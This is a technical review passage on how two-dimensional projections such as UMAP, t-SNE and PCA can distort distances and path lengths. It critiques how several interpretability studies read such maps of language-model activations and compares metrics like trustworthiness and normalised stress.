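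The relation between distance and number of steps is more informative than the shape of the path. In *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, Moore and Ahmed (2017) proposed using this relation to distinguish high-dimensional random walks from low-dimensional ones. They applied it to the evolution of the influenza strain H3N2, which fits well on a two-dimensional map. The data were consistent with a high-dimensional walk, and a low-dimensional walk was very unlikely to have produced them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein later corrected several errors in the paper's mathematics but kept its general approach.

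The relation also helps to distinguish wandering from steady movement. In a high-dimensional random walk, positions 100 steps apart are about ten times as far apart as successive ones, whereas in steady movement along a line they are 100 times as far apart. Cosine distance squares these factors when the angles are small, so wandering would make it rise in proportion to the number of conversation turns, while steady movement would make it rise with the square of that number.

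A UMAP projection probably can't distinguish the two cases. In both, an activation's nearest neighbours are those closest to it in time, so UMAP links nearly the same pairs.

### Decay towards a centre

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with a pull towards a centre, a simple model for a conversation that converges on a particular state. At each step, the position shrinks by a fraction α before the random step is added:

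x_t = (1 − α) x_(t−1) + random step

In many dimensions, the walk doesn't reach the centre. It settles at a distance of about

1 / √(α(2 − α))

step lengths and continues to move around a sphere of that radius. For α = 0.01, the radius is about seven step lengths. Simulations of 3,000 steps in 30,000 dimensions matched the formula well.

A walk that starts far outside the sphere approaches it, and its distance to the centre then levels off. The pull continues and the state keeps moving during this plateau, and the path length keeps growing at the same rate. A single decay rate fitted to the whole distance curve would mix the approach with the plateau.

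With a weak pull (α = 0.0001), PCA maps over 1,000 steps looked almost identical to those of a free random walk. At α = 0.1, the smooth curves had disappeared.

### Horseshoes and apparent oscillations

Multidimensional scaling often bends ordered data into a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses the effect by comparing the 2005 voting records of legislators in the United States House of Representatives. Textbooks attribute horseshoes to ordered data in which only the short distances are accurate. The paper shows mathematically that reducing the influence of long distances with an exponential formula can also produce them.

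Cosine distances along a trajectory can also level off. If similarity fades as activations get farther apart in the sequence, all widely separated pairs end up at about the same cosine distance. A straight line would place its ends much farther apart than other remote pairs, so the map bends the line to bring them closer together. A reader may then mistake this bend for the trajectory turning back towards its start.

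PCA can also create apparent oscillations. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula, the third component of a random walk goes through one and a half cycles and the fourth through two. Plotted against time, these components look like regular waves, although no repeating process generates the walk. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn about such patterns in general in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on a neuroscience paper by Shinn. The directions PCA finds need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

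### Continuous paths that break apart

UMAP can break a continuous trajectory into separate pieces. In *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) repeated Chari and Pachter's analysis of cells from the developing human forebrain. They estimated RNA velocity, the direction in which each cell's gene activity is changing, and drew it as arrows on several kinds of map. t-SNE and especially UMAP broke up the developmental path, so the arrows no longer formed a continuous flow.

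Saidi and colleagues' new projection, EmbedOR, kept the path whole, as did PHATE, a projection designed for trajectories. The two maps also showed matching flows, although Saidi and colleagues judged all of this by eye.

EmbedOR starts from a nearest-neighbour graph and checks whether the two ends of each link share neighbours. It lengthens links that form bottlenecks between groups, then measures the distance between any two points as the shortest route through the graph. Unlike UMAP, it uses this distance even for unlinked pairs, so the repulsion between unlinked points depends on their graph distance.

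An unbroken path can still have the wrong distances. Saidi and colleagues mapped 25,000 stem cells collected over time and compared the distance between two cells on the map with the difference in their collection times.

| Projection | Rank correlation with time difference |
|---|---|
| EmbedOR | 0.65 |
| t-SNE | 0.63 |
| UMAP | 0.61 |
| PHATE | 0.57 |

UMAP broke up the later part of this trajectory but scored higher than PHATE. The comparison somewhat favours UMAP and t-SNE, because Saidi and colleagues searched over settings for those two methods and used the best results, but left EmbedOR at its defaults. Time is only a rough substitute for distance, since cells can develop at different speeds.

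On simulated shapes, where Saidi and colleagues knew the true distances, the best method depended on the shape. For a branching tree, UMAP with tuned settings had a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.81 for EmbedOR. For a set of circles, tuned UMAP scored 0.48 and EmbedOR 0.78. PHATE scored between 0.25 and 0.49 on all four shapes, although its maps avoided the breaks that appeared in UMAP's.

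A jump in a language model's path across a UMAP map could be a sudden change in the model's state or a break that the projection introduced. The size of the same step in the original space would show which. Even if the jump is only a break, a path length calculated from the map counts it as movement.

### The same writing in three feature spaces

A ranking by path length can depend on how researchers represent the data, even without a two-dimensional map. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared the writing of 412 people over at least five years with text from three language models, DeepSeek V1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For every human document, each model wrote one of similar length on the same topic.

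The study measured the text, not the models' activations. Cao and colleagues averaged each author's documents by year and added up the straight-line distances between successive years. They did this in three feature spaces:

- a semantic space of 384 dimensions, from the text-encoding model SBERT
- a space of 20 features, including estimated personality traits, sentiment and readability
- a lexical space, from weighted word frequencies (TF-IDF) reduced to ten dimensions.

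The table gives the share of authors whose human trajectory exceeded the matching model trajectory, as a range across the three models.

| Feature space | Longer path | Greater net displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 75% to 85% | 70% to 75% |
| Personality, sentiment and style | 76% to 97% | 63% to 95% |
| Lexical | 20% to 33% | 23% to 31% |

People usually moved farther than the models in the first two spaces, and the models usually moved farther in the lexical space. Both results can be correct because a writer can change vocabulary without changing the subject much. A claim that models "drift less" than people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the space.

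The semantic result held with a different text encoder, E5-Large, although people had the longer path in only about 68% of comparisons on average. The lexical space was reduced to ten dimensions, so some of the reversal in that space could come from the reduction rather than from word choice. In the 20-feature space, Cao and colleagues didn't put the features on a common scale before calculating distances. Features with large numerical ranges, such as word counts and readability scores, probably contribute much more to the path length than the personality estimates do.

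Cao and colleagues avoided one sampling problem by counting only the year-to-year steps available for both the person and the model, so a longer record couldn't produce a longer path by itself. Variation between documents is harder to exclude, because each yearly point in the academic part of the data is a single abstract. If people's documents differed more from one another than the model's did, people would have longer paths and larger net displacements even without any gradual change over the years.

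The ratio of path length to net displacement showed no consistent difference between people and models in any of the three spaces. This is consistent with independent variation that differs in size between people and models, because the size cancels in the ratio. Gradual change at different speeds could also give equal ratios. Shuffling the order of each author's years would help separate the two explanations, because it would lengthen the path if the change were gradual but make no difference on average if the years varied independently.

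## How published studies of language models read their projections

A map can illustrate a result, suggest a hypothesis to test in the original space, or serve as the evidence itself. Papers on language models often use one map in more than one of these ways, so readers have to check what supports each claim. The few papers selected here show how errors arise and which measurements prevent them, but they can't show how often interpretability researchers misread their maps.

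### A map of addition

*The Shape of Addition* examines why Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, makes mistakes when it adds long numbers. The model added three 10-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems, writing each sum one digit at a time from the left. The paper analyses the final-layer activation from which the model produced the fifth digit. The paper cut off each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect this activation.

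The correct digit depends on the raw sum, which is the total of the three digits in a column, and the carry, which is the 0, 1 or 2 from the columns to the right. If the raw sum is 13, the digit is 3 with no carry, 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2.

The paper reduced the activations to two dimensions using UMAP with cosine distance, 300 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.3. It also added ten landmarks, the vectors the model uses to score the digits 0 to 9 as its next token. On the map, the activations formed ten clusters around the landmarks, according to the digit the model wrote. Each cluster contained three strips, one for each carry.

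Strips whose raw sums had the same last digit joined into paths through neighbouring clusters. In the example above, the path runs from 3 through 4 to 5 as the carry increases. Wrong answers lay mostly in the sparse areas between clusters or strips. The paper concludes that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and makes a mistake when noise pushes that quantity past a threshold.

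Each path joins activations from many different problems, so it doesn't show a single computation unfolding. Its length on the map doesn't measure how much changes inside the model.

### What the trustworthiness score covers

The paper compared three maps of these activations by trustworthiness, which falls when neighbours on the map are not neighbours in the original space. UMAP scored 0.9953, t-SNE 0.9907 and PCA 0.8633.

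The scores use each activation's 50 nearest neighbours. Ten digits and three carries make 30 groups, so 10,000 activations would give about 330 per group. An activation's 50 nearest neighbours on the map would then mostly come from its own group, and moving whole groups to different places on the map would have little effect on the score. A trustworthiness of 0.995 is therefore evidence for the map's fine detail, but not for the order of the clusters or the distances between them.

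UMAP and t-SNE both showed the clusters and the strips, and the paper treats this agreement as strong evidence that the paths exist in the original space. The agreement is good evidence about which points are neighbours, but not about lengths, which both methods can distort.

The PCA map showed only the digit clusters. Its two components captured 18% of the variance, and the differences between carries may lie mostly in directions that PCA dropped.

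A landmark in the middle of a cluster has its nearest activations there, but they may still be far from it, because UMAP links even remote points at full strength. According to the paper, the landmarks don't alter the geometry of the activations on the map. This is plausible, because landmarks can take up at most 10 of each activation's 300 links.

### Evidence that does not depend on the map

The best evidence for the threshold explanation involves no activations at all. The paper defines a "carry potential", a number whose whole part is the carry. If the next two columns to the right have raw sums of 14 and 11 and there are no others, the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. If the model estimates this number with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, then

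chance of error = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of the carry potential and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers carries that are too low and the second covers carries that are too high.

The formula fitted the observed error rates well (R² = 0.80) with σ at about 0.05. It predicts an error rate of 50% when the carry potential is a whole number, about 16% when it is 0.05 from a whole number and about 2% when it is 0.1 away. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. These results depend only on the problems and the model's answers, so a projection can't distort them.

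The paper also reports results from small classifiers, called probes, trained on the original activations. The probes identified the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6% accuracy, the carry with 96.8% and the digit the model wrote with 98.8%. The activations therefore differ by carry and raw sum, regardless of what the map shows. A probe for the correct digit, which the model sometimes failed to write, reached 94.9%.

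A correction method based on two such probes gave further support. One probe estimated the raw sum and the other estimated the carry potential, and the method replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. A stricter version scored 86.7%. Supplying it with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true raw sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry estimate was the weaker of the two.

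### Cosine distances along a path

For the path from 3 through 4 to 5, the paper measured the cosine distance from each activation to the average activation of the middle group, in which the model correctly wrote 4 with a carry of 1. Plotted against carry potential, the distance formed a V. The same pattern appeared in the original 2,560 dimensions for all ten paths, with exceptions near the two that cross from 9 to 0. This method measures cosine distance directly, so it doesn't depend on UMAP's layout.

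However, the V alone doesn't show that the three groups lie along a line. If they were all equally far apart, the distance to the middle group would still fall and then rise. The distance between the two end groups would distinguish these cases, because on a nearly straight path it would be greater than the distance from either end to the middle. Activations for wrong answers fell between the main groups on this plot, which is better evidence for a continuous path.

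The paper also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each path in the original space with three methods. It reports consistently low values for single paths and a larger linear dimension for all the paths together. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that a faithful flat map exists.

The layer-by-layer estimates also show that such figures can be imprecise. After layer 31, one path had a slightly higher estimated nonlinear dimension than the full set of activations that contains it. A subset can't have a higher dimension than the whole set, so the difference probably comes from the estimation method or from how densely the points sample each set.

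### The steering test

The paper tested whether a direction in activation space affects the answer. It took the direction from the average activation for a correct 4 to the average for a correct 5, then added different amounts of it to final-layer activations. The table gives the approximate amount at which the answer to each of four examples switched between 4 and 5. Positive amounts favour 5.

| Correct digit | Digit written | Carry potential | Push needed |
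|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

The two wrong answers, both close to the threshold of 2, switched with smaller pushes than the correct ones, as the paper's explanation predicts. The test takes place entirely in the original space.

Pushing activations along the direction gives weaker evidence that the direction represents a continuous carry. After this point, the model only normalises the activations and scores tokens. Because the direction runs from activations that produce a 4 to activations that produce a 5, a push along it would probably favour 5 even if the model stored the carry in some other form. The size of the push needed may mostly reflect how close the scores for 4 and 5 were to begin with. Four examples from one path also can't show how consistent the pattern is.

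### Claims that still rest on the map

At the position the paper studied, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by one. The paper attributes the rarity of larger errors, and of errors that wrap around between 9 and 0, partly to the distance between the clusters for 0 and 9, but UMAP does not calibrate that distance. The exceptions near the 9–0 boundary in the cosine measurements are consistent with this explanation, but a table of cosine distances between the average activations for all ten digits would test it directly.

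UMAP maps for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed similar clusters and paths, but the overall curve was slightly different for Gemma. This may not reflect a difference between the models, because the curve of a UMAP map can change with the settings or the random seed. The error rates give firmer support for the comparison between the models, since both made more mistakes near whole-number carry potentials.

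When the model added four numbers, the paths crossed and overlapped on the map. The paper attributes the overlaps to projection and reports that they disappear in three dimensions. This is plausible, since paths that cross in two dimensions can be separate in three. But the three-dimensional picture is also a UMAP map, and UMAP can create separation that the data don't contain. Repeating the cosine measurements on these sums would be a more independent test.

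### Gaps in the layer-by-layer maps

*The Shape of Addition* used Aligned UMAP to follow the activations through the network. This method fits the maps of successive layers jointly and penalises large changes in a point's position from one layer to the next. From layer 1 to layer 23, the activations formed ten clusters based on the previous digit, each containing ten smaller clusters. At layer 24, they collapsed into an ellipse, which gradually separated into the raw-sum paths.

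Probes trained on each layer provide independent evidence of the change at layer 24. Their accuracy at identifying the current digit was close to chance in earlier layers and rose suddenly at layer 24.

In the last layers, however, the paths appeared as separate pieces on the Aligned UMAP map, whereas the ordinary UMAP map had shown them as continuous. The paper attributes the gaps to Aligned UMAP's penalty on movement, which it argues kept points near their positions in the early clusters. It treats the ordinary map as showing the true geometry.

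That explanation fits how Aligned UMAP works, but the paper doesn't test it against the original distances. The ordinary map was also made with UMAP and may have its own errors. Elsewhere, the paper treats similar gaps as real. In maps of activations from small transformers trained only on arithmetic, it found continuous bridges between clusters in a partly trained model but more isolated clusters in a fully trained one, and it suggests that full training sharpened the boundaries. A real gap looks the same on the map as one created by UMAP, so only a comparison with the original space can distinguish them.

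The penalty also affects trajectories measured across layers on these maps. It pulls each activation's position towards its position at the previous layer, which shortens the apparent movement. A stronger penalty would give a shorter path through the same activations.

### Distances between reasoning steps

Sun and colleagues used t-SNE only to illustrate their results. Their maps showed activations from different reasoning steps moving into separate regions in deeper layers. They tested this separation by training linear classifiers on the original activations. For step 5, accuracy at layer 0 ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across three versions of Llama and exceeded 0.90 only after layer 6. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59, so having thousands of dimensions to fit does not by itself explain the high accuracy in deeper layers.

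They also compared correct and incorrect solutions by the average distance between successive steps, measured in the original space at the final layer.

| Move | Euclidean: correct | Euclidean: incorrect | Cosine: correct | Cosine: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

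The first move was almost the same for both groups. The last was about 12% shorter in Euclidean distance for incorrect solutions. Converting the average cosine distances to angles gives about 49 degrees for correct solutions and 45 for incorrect ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups did not overlap for either of the late moves, so the differences are unlikely to be due to random variation. But a t-SNE map can easily change the ratio between two distances by more than 12%, so it couldn't have shown this difference reliably.

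Sun and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer would be correct. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen incorrect solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier reached 0.87 at the best layer when it used features from late steps, and averaged about 0.63 across layers when it used features from early steps. A classifier that used only the number of steps scored 0.65.

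They conclude that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself, but their averages over three random seeds don't clearly support this. After the same reduction to 128 dimensions, the best average AUC was 0.853 for features that included the last move and 0.859 for the final activation alone. The final activation may therefore already contain nearly all the useful information. This weakness is unrelated to the two-dimensional maps.

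The predictor also transferred poorly. Trained on school mathematics problems, it scored 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on general-knowledge questions and 0.60 on the original type of problem when the model could choose its own format. A difference in path geometry on one task therefore may not carry over to another, even when researchers measure it correctly.

In one part of the study, Sun and colleagues did use distances after a projection. To correct errors during reasoning, they compared each new activation with the average for correct solutions in a 128-dimensional PCA space. Because PCA doesn't lengthen distances, a large deviation in this space is at least as large in the original space. Pushing deviating activations back towards the average raised accuracy on six-step problems from 75.4% to 83.0%, but made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer.

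### A conclusion that the measurements contradict

Some models reason through a series of internal vectors instead of writing out their steps. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of training such models: COCONUT, which gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors, and CODI, which trains a model to match its own written reasoning. Both models were versions of GPT-2 small, and each produced six vectors of 768 numbers for each of 8,792 mathematics problems. The study also tested versions with additional SIM-CoT training, which ties each vector to a written step.

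Duraipandian and colleagues calculated all their metrics from the original vectors and used projections only for pictures. In their discussion, however, they based claims about the models' strategies on a projection called DMD (dynamic mode decomposition), which fits a linear rule for how each vector leads to the next and plots the data along the rule's main directions. COCONUT's vectors started near the centre of this picture and spread out, which the researchers interpreted as the model maintaining many lines of reasoning at once. CODI's vectors formed two tight groups, which they interpreted as a form of classification.

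Other projections of the same vectors suggest different stories:

- **COCONUT's last step.** On the DMD picture, the vectors spread out towards the end, and the study describes the model as unstable and expanding. On the t-SNE map, early vectors are scattered and many of the last ones form a compact island, which the study describes as a collapse into one region.
- **CODI's first and last steps.** UMAP puts them in the same cluster, with the middle steps in another. PCA puts them in separate groups on opposite sides of the map.
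- **CODI with SIM-CoT.** In two dimensions, DMD shows tighter groups than before. In three dimensions, it shows the vectors spreading out from the centre.

PCA gives firmer information than UMAP about CODI's first and last steps. The two groups are more than 60 units apart along the first principal component, so unless the study rescaled the axes, their vectors are at least that far apart in the original space. The groups share a cluster on the UMAP map, but this sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on their distance in the original space.

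Path lengths on COCONUT's UMAP map would be unreliable. Each of the six steps occupies its own region, and the study used only five neighbours, so UMAP probably linked few vectors in one step to vectors in the next.

The discussion and appendix conflict most clearly on path length. The discussion states that shorter, simpler paths lead to correct answers in CODI. The appendix sums the Euclidean distances between the original vectors and reports that correct answers had slightly longer paths for both methods, with and without SIM-CoT. This measured result should take precedence over the discussion's claim about CODI.

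### Six steps and a stability measure

The original-space metrics in the study by Duraipandian and colleagues have limits of their own. To classify CODI as stable and COCONUT as unstable, they used the logarithm of the ratio between successive step lengths:

λ(t) = ln(length of step t / length of step t − 1)

λ is positive when the steps are getting longer and negative when they are getting shorter. Six vectors have five steps between them, so there are only four values of λ. When these are added, the middle steps cancel, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the last step's length to the first's. The average therefore depends only on the first and last steps.

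The study calls λ a substitute for Lyapunov sensitivity, which describes whether two trajectories that start close together move apart. Step lengths along a single trajectory can't show this, because two trajectories could take shrinking steps in different directions and still separate. Six vectors also can't show where a model would settle after many more.

Duraipandian and colleagues also ran a more direct test by adding noise to the input and measuring how far the vectors moved. Relative to the vectors' length, the movement was larger for COCONUT with SIM-CoT than for CODI with SIM-CoT. The researchers attribute this to COCONUT's shorter vectors, since the same movement is a larger proportion of a shorter vector. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference reflects stability.

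### Divergence without a steady rate

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how two nearly identical runs of a language model diverge. They made tiny changes to a prompt's input vectors and had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generate text from each version, always choosing the most likely token. They measured the cosine distance between the two runs' final-layer activations, using a sliding window of 16 tokens to reduce noise. They did not project the activations into a two-dimensional map.

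In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between the runs stayed small or shrank. Then one run produced a different token, which became part of the input for everything that followed, and the distance rose quickly to a plateau.

Researchers usually describe how two runs separate by fitting exponential growth, d₀e^(λt), to the distance between them and reporting λ. Jaca and colleagues found that these fits were generally poor because the distance rose in jumps. Suppose the distance stays at 0.001 for 100 tokens and then jumps to 0.5. The growth rate calculated from the distances before and after the jump is ln(500)/100, or about 0.06 per token. If the jump comes after 500 tokens, the rate is about 0.01. The rate differs only because the two runs stayed together for longer, although it appears to describe steady growth.

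Jaca and colleagues therefore also counted the tokens before the two runs first differed. This count uses no distances, so it doesn't depend on a projection or on the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance. They used it to test the role of attention, which lets a transformer use earlier tokens, by restricting attention to a window of recent tokens. With a very short window, the runs diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window while the runs were still identical. With a long window, they diverged after a delay.

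The choice of distance matters even in the original space. The study compared several measures on one pair of runs, and some rose abruptly when the first token differed while others rose gradually. Replacing the activations with vectors from a sentence encoder also smoothed the jumps. A gradual curve may therefore come from averaging over many tokens, even if the change inside the model is sudden.

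The study used recurrence plots to show single trajectories. A recurrence plot is a square grid with a mark at row i and column j wherever the activations at tokens i and j are closer than some threshold. The plot doesn't project the activations into two dimensions, so every mark is correct for the distance and threshold used. Blocks along the diagonal showed periods when the activations stayed in one region before moving to another.

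Jaca and colleagues set the threshold for their recurrence plots so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 3%, received a mark. Any marked pair is closer than any unmarked pair in the same plot, but multiplying every distance by ten would leave the plot unchanged. The plot therefore can't show which of two trajectories covers more distance.

### Large-scale features of a model in training

*Embryology of a Language Model* relies more heavily on UMAP. It studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For each token in its context, the paper calculated one number per head to describe how changes in that head relate to the model's prediction. It then used UMAP to map these 16-number vectors at four points in training. The maps show a long, thin shape, which the paper calls a "rainbow serpent", with coloured bands for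 different kinds of token.

The paper gives two reasons to trust its main observations. They concern large-scale features, and they depend on neighbours that are also close in the original space. The second reason is stronger, because large-scale features are not always reliable, as Chari and Pachter showed by ranking the distances between whole groups of cells.

The paper shows that the data are long and thin in the original 16 dimensions, which supports the serpent's overall shape. The first principal component held 98.8% of the variance early in training and 95.2% at the end, so the standard deviation along any other principal direction was at most 11% of that along the first component early on, and at most 22% at the end.

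These figures also mean that a PCA map would have suited this dataset. Two components would have kept at least 95% of the average squared distance, and readers could have compared lengths and widths directly. The paper used UMAP for its speed and its accuracy about local structure, and UMAP may show small groups of tokens more clearly. But the UMAP picture doesn't show the true ratio of length to width.

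On the map, the serpent appears to thicken during training as the model learns induction, the ability to continue a sequence that it has already seen in the text. The paper checks this in the original space, where the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The thickening therefore corresponds to a change in the vectors, but the amount of thickening on the map doesn't measure how large that change is.

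The paper's main discovery is a "spacing fin", a group of space and line-break tokens that sticks out from the serpent's body. Tokens farther out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces. The average of the original vectors also changes with the number of preceding spaces, so the map led the researchers to a real pattern in the data.

The fin's apparent history has less support. The maps show it separate from the body at step 9,000, joined at one end by step 17,500, and joined at both ends by the end of training. The initial gap also appears with 125 neighbours instead of 45, so it isn't specific to one setting. But UMAP can split continuous data, and a few links can hold two groups together on a map. A researcher could test whether the fin really joined the body by using the original 16 numbers to count how many of the fin's tokens have nearest neighbours in the body at each stage.

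## Checks that compare a map with the original space

Counting a token's neighbours among the original vectors tests one claim about one part of a map, while other checks score the whole map against the original space. Each score measures a particular property, so a high score supports some readings of the map and is irrelevant to others.

Every check requires choosing a distance in the original space. A check that uses only ranks gives the same score for cosine distance, angular distance and straight-line distance between activations scaled to length 1. For a check that uses the distances themselves, angular and straight-line distance are better choices than cosine distance because they obey the triangle inequality.

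### Trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour overlap

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* gives the formula as

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (r_i(j) − k)

where n is the number of activations and r_i(j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the original space, with 1 for the nearest. The sum covers every pair in which j is one of i's k nearest neighbours on the map but not in the original space.

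Continuity penalises missing neighbours, so it falls when a map splits up a group of activations, whereas trustworthiness falls when a map puts unrelated activations together. The formula for continuity is the same as for trustworthiness, except that the sum covers original neighbours that the map moved out of the nearest k, and the ranks are those on the map. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, compare trustworthiness and continuity to precision and recall.

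Trustworthiness is easy to misread because a random map scores about 0.5, not 0. A map can also score high after losing most of the original neighbours. Suppose a map of 10,000 activations gets all 15 of every activation's nearest neighbours wrong, but the false neighbours ranked 115th on average in the original space. Their ranks exceed the neighbourhood size, k = 15, by an average of 100, so trustworthiness is 1 − 200/19,954, or about 0.99.

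Neighbour overlap would be 0 for the same map. It is the share of the k original neighbours that are still among the k nearest on the map:

overlap = s / k

where s is the number on both lists. The related Jaccard similarity is s / (2k − s). A random map has an expected overlap of about k/n, which is close to 0 for large datasets.

All three scores help test whether activations belong to the same group, but only at the chosen k. A researcher should therefore calculate them for several values of k, including some larger than the size of the groups in question.

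### The Shepard diagram and its correlations

A Shepard diagram is a scatter plot with one dot for each pair of activations. The horizontal axis shows the pair's original distance, and the vertical axis shows its distance on the map. Since 10,000 activations make about 50 million pairs, researchers usually plot a random sample.

The Pearson correlation measures how close the dots are to a straight line:

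r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The Spearman correlation applies this formula to the ranks of the distances. It therefore tests the reading "A is closer to B than to C". On a small dataset about wine, Smelser and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.36 for an MDS map and 0.001 for a random one.

Neither correlation measures whether the map preserves ratios between distances. If every map distance equals the original distance plus 10, both correlations are 1, even though original distances of 1 and 2 become 11 and 12. Ratios are preserved only if the dots lie on a straight line through the origin. This is easier to check on logarithmic axes, where the dots follow a line of slope p if map distance is proportional to the original distance raised to the power p. Ratios are preserved only if p is 1.

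A random sample of pairs is unsuitable for checking a claim about path length. Path length depends only on the distances between successive activations, and those pairs are a tiny fraction of all pairs. A map can therefore distort nearly all of them without much affecting the correlation between map distances and original distances. Plotting the successive pairs in a separate diagram avoids this problem.

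### Normalised stress and the size of the map

Normalised stress compares the distances directly:

stress = √(Σ(x − y)² / Σx²)

A value of 0.2 means that the typical error is 20% of the typical original distance, with both measured as root mean squares. Unlike a correlation, the score depends on the size of the map. If a researcher multiplies every map distance by α, the sum of squared errors becomes

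Σ(x − αy)² = Σx² − 2αΣxy + α²Σy²

The stress is 1 when α is 0, falls to a minimum at α = Σxy/Σy², and then rises without limit.

Different projections produce maps of very different sizes, so comparing their stress at those sizes is arbitrary. Smelser and colleagues showed this with an MDS map, a t-SNE map and a random map of Iris, a standard dataset of flower measurements. They could produce all six possible rankings by resizing the maps. The random map scored best when all three were enlarged more than about nine times. They also found that t-SNE's loss, another common score, changes with size.

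Their remedy, scale-normalised stress, uses the value of α that gives each map its lowest stress. Substituting that value gives

scale-normalised stress = √(1 − (Σxy)² / (Σx² × Σy²))

This measure is 0 only when every map distance is the same multiple of the original distance, so a value of 0 guarantees that the ratios between distances are correct. Ordinary normalised stress gives the same guarantee, but it reaches 0 only if the map is also at the original scale. Values above 0 are harder to interpret because long distances contribute most to both sums, so errors in a trajectory's steps may have little effect if the steps are all short.

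### A map that passes most of the checks

Suppose six activations form two clusters on an arc, one at 0, 1 and 2 degrees and the other at 100, 101 and 102 degrees. On a map, they appear along a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The distances within each cluster are right, but the distance between the cluster centres is 10 instead of 100.

With k = 2, every activation's neighbours are the other two members of its cluster, both in the original space and on the map. The map also preserves the order of all 15 distances.

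| Check | Score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 1 | 1 |
| Continuity | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 1 |
| Normalised stress | 0.90 | 0 |
| Normalised stress, with the map ten times larger | 0.15 | 0 |
| Scale-normalised stress | 0.15 | 0 |

Normalised stress is the only measure that gives a poor score, and enlarging the same map is enough to correct it. Scale-normalised stress stays low because it scales the map to fit the long distances, leaving the error in the short ones.

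The error changes which of two paths is longer. In the original space, a trajectory that visits the six activations in order is 102 degrees long, and one that takes 20 one-degree steps inside a cluster is 20 degrees long. On the map, the first has a length of 12 and the second has a length of 20.

Dividing each map distance by its original distance is simpler and reveals the problem. The ratio is 1 for every pair within a cluster and about 0.1 for every pair between clusters. Researchers who want to compare lengths on a map should calculate this ratio for the pairs in their claim and report how much it varies.

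| Reading | Relevant check | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| These activations form one group | Trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour overlap at several values of k | Distances between groups |
| A is closer to B than to C | Spearman correlation, or the share of such triples in the right order | Ratios of distances |
| This path is twice as long as that one | Ratio of map distance to original distance for each step | Distances between other pairs |
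| Similarity to the start halves every ten steps | The same decay calculated in the original space | None that come from the map |

### Newer tools and their tests

**Angles between classes.** The Class Angular Distortion Index (CADI), which Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026) introduced in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, tests whether each class keeps its shape as seen from other classes. It takes a point i in one class and two points j and k in another, and measures the angle at i between the directions to j and k. If this angle is θ in the original space and φ on the map, then

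CADI = average of (cos θ − cos φ)²

A perfect map scores 0. The score needs class labels, but it doesn't depend on the size of the map. The full calculation is slow, so Gunaratne and colleagues sample 40 triples for each data point.

In one test, the data lay on five spheres nested inside each other. A UMAP map got the best silhouette score, although it drew the spheres as separate blobs. A random map did best on another score, based on the centres of the classes, because all five centres coincide. The map that did best on CADI showed more of the nesting, but it came from AngleEmbedding, which Gunaratne and colleagues trained to minimise CADI, so its first place is weak evidence for either the score or the projection.

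Like MERCAT, CADI uses angles at data points, not at the origin, so it doesn't test cosine distance. It is also poor at detecting wrong distances between compact clusters that are far apart. If a cluster 2 units wide moves from 100 units away to 10 units away, the angle it spans grows from about 1 degree to 11, but the squared difference in cosines is only about 0.0004.

The Saturn coefficient combines local and global structure in a single score from 0 to 1. In *The advantages of our proposed Saturn coefficient over continuity and trustworthiness*, Chicco, Melzi and colleagues recommend it for choosing UMAP settings. They compared it with the two older scores, continuity and trustworthiness, partly by checking whether clusters found in the original data were preserved on the map. They report that the results supported their coefficient on all four artificial datasets and on seven real biomedical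 ones. Their abstract gives the number of real datasets as ten in one place and fifteen in another, so the success rate on real data is either 70% or 47%.

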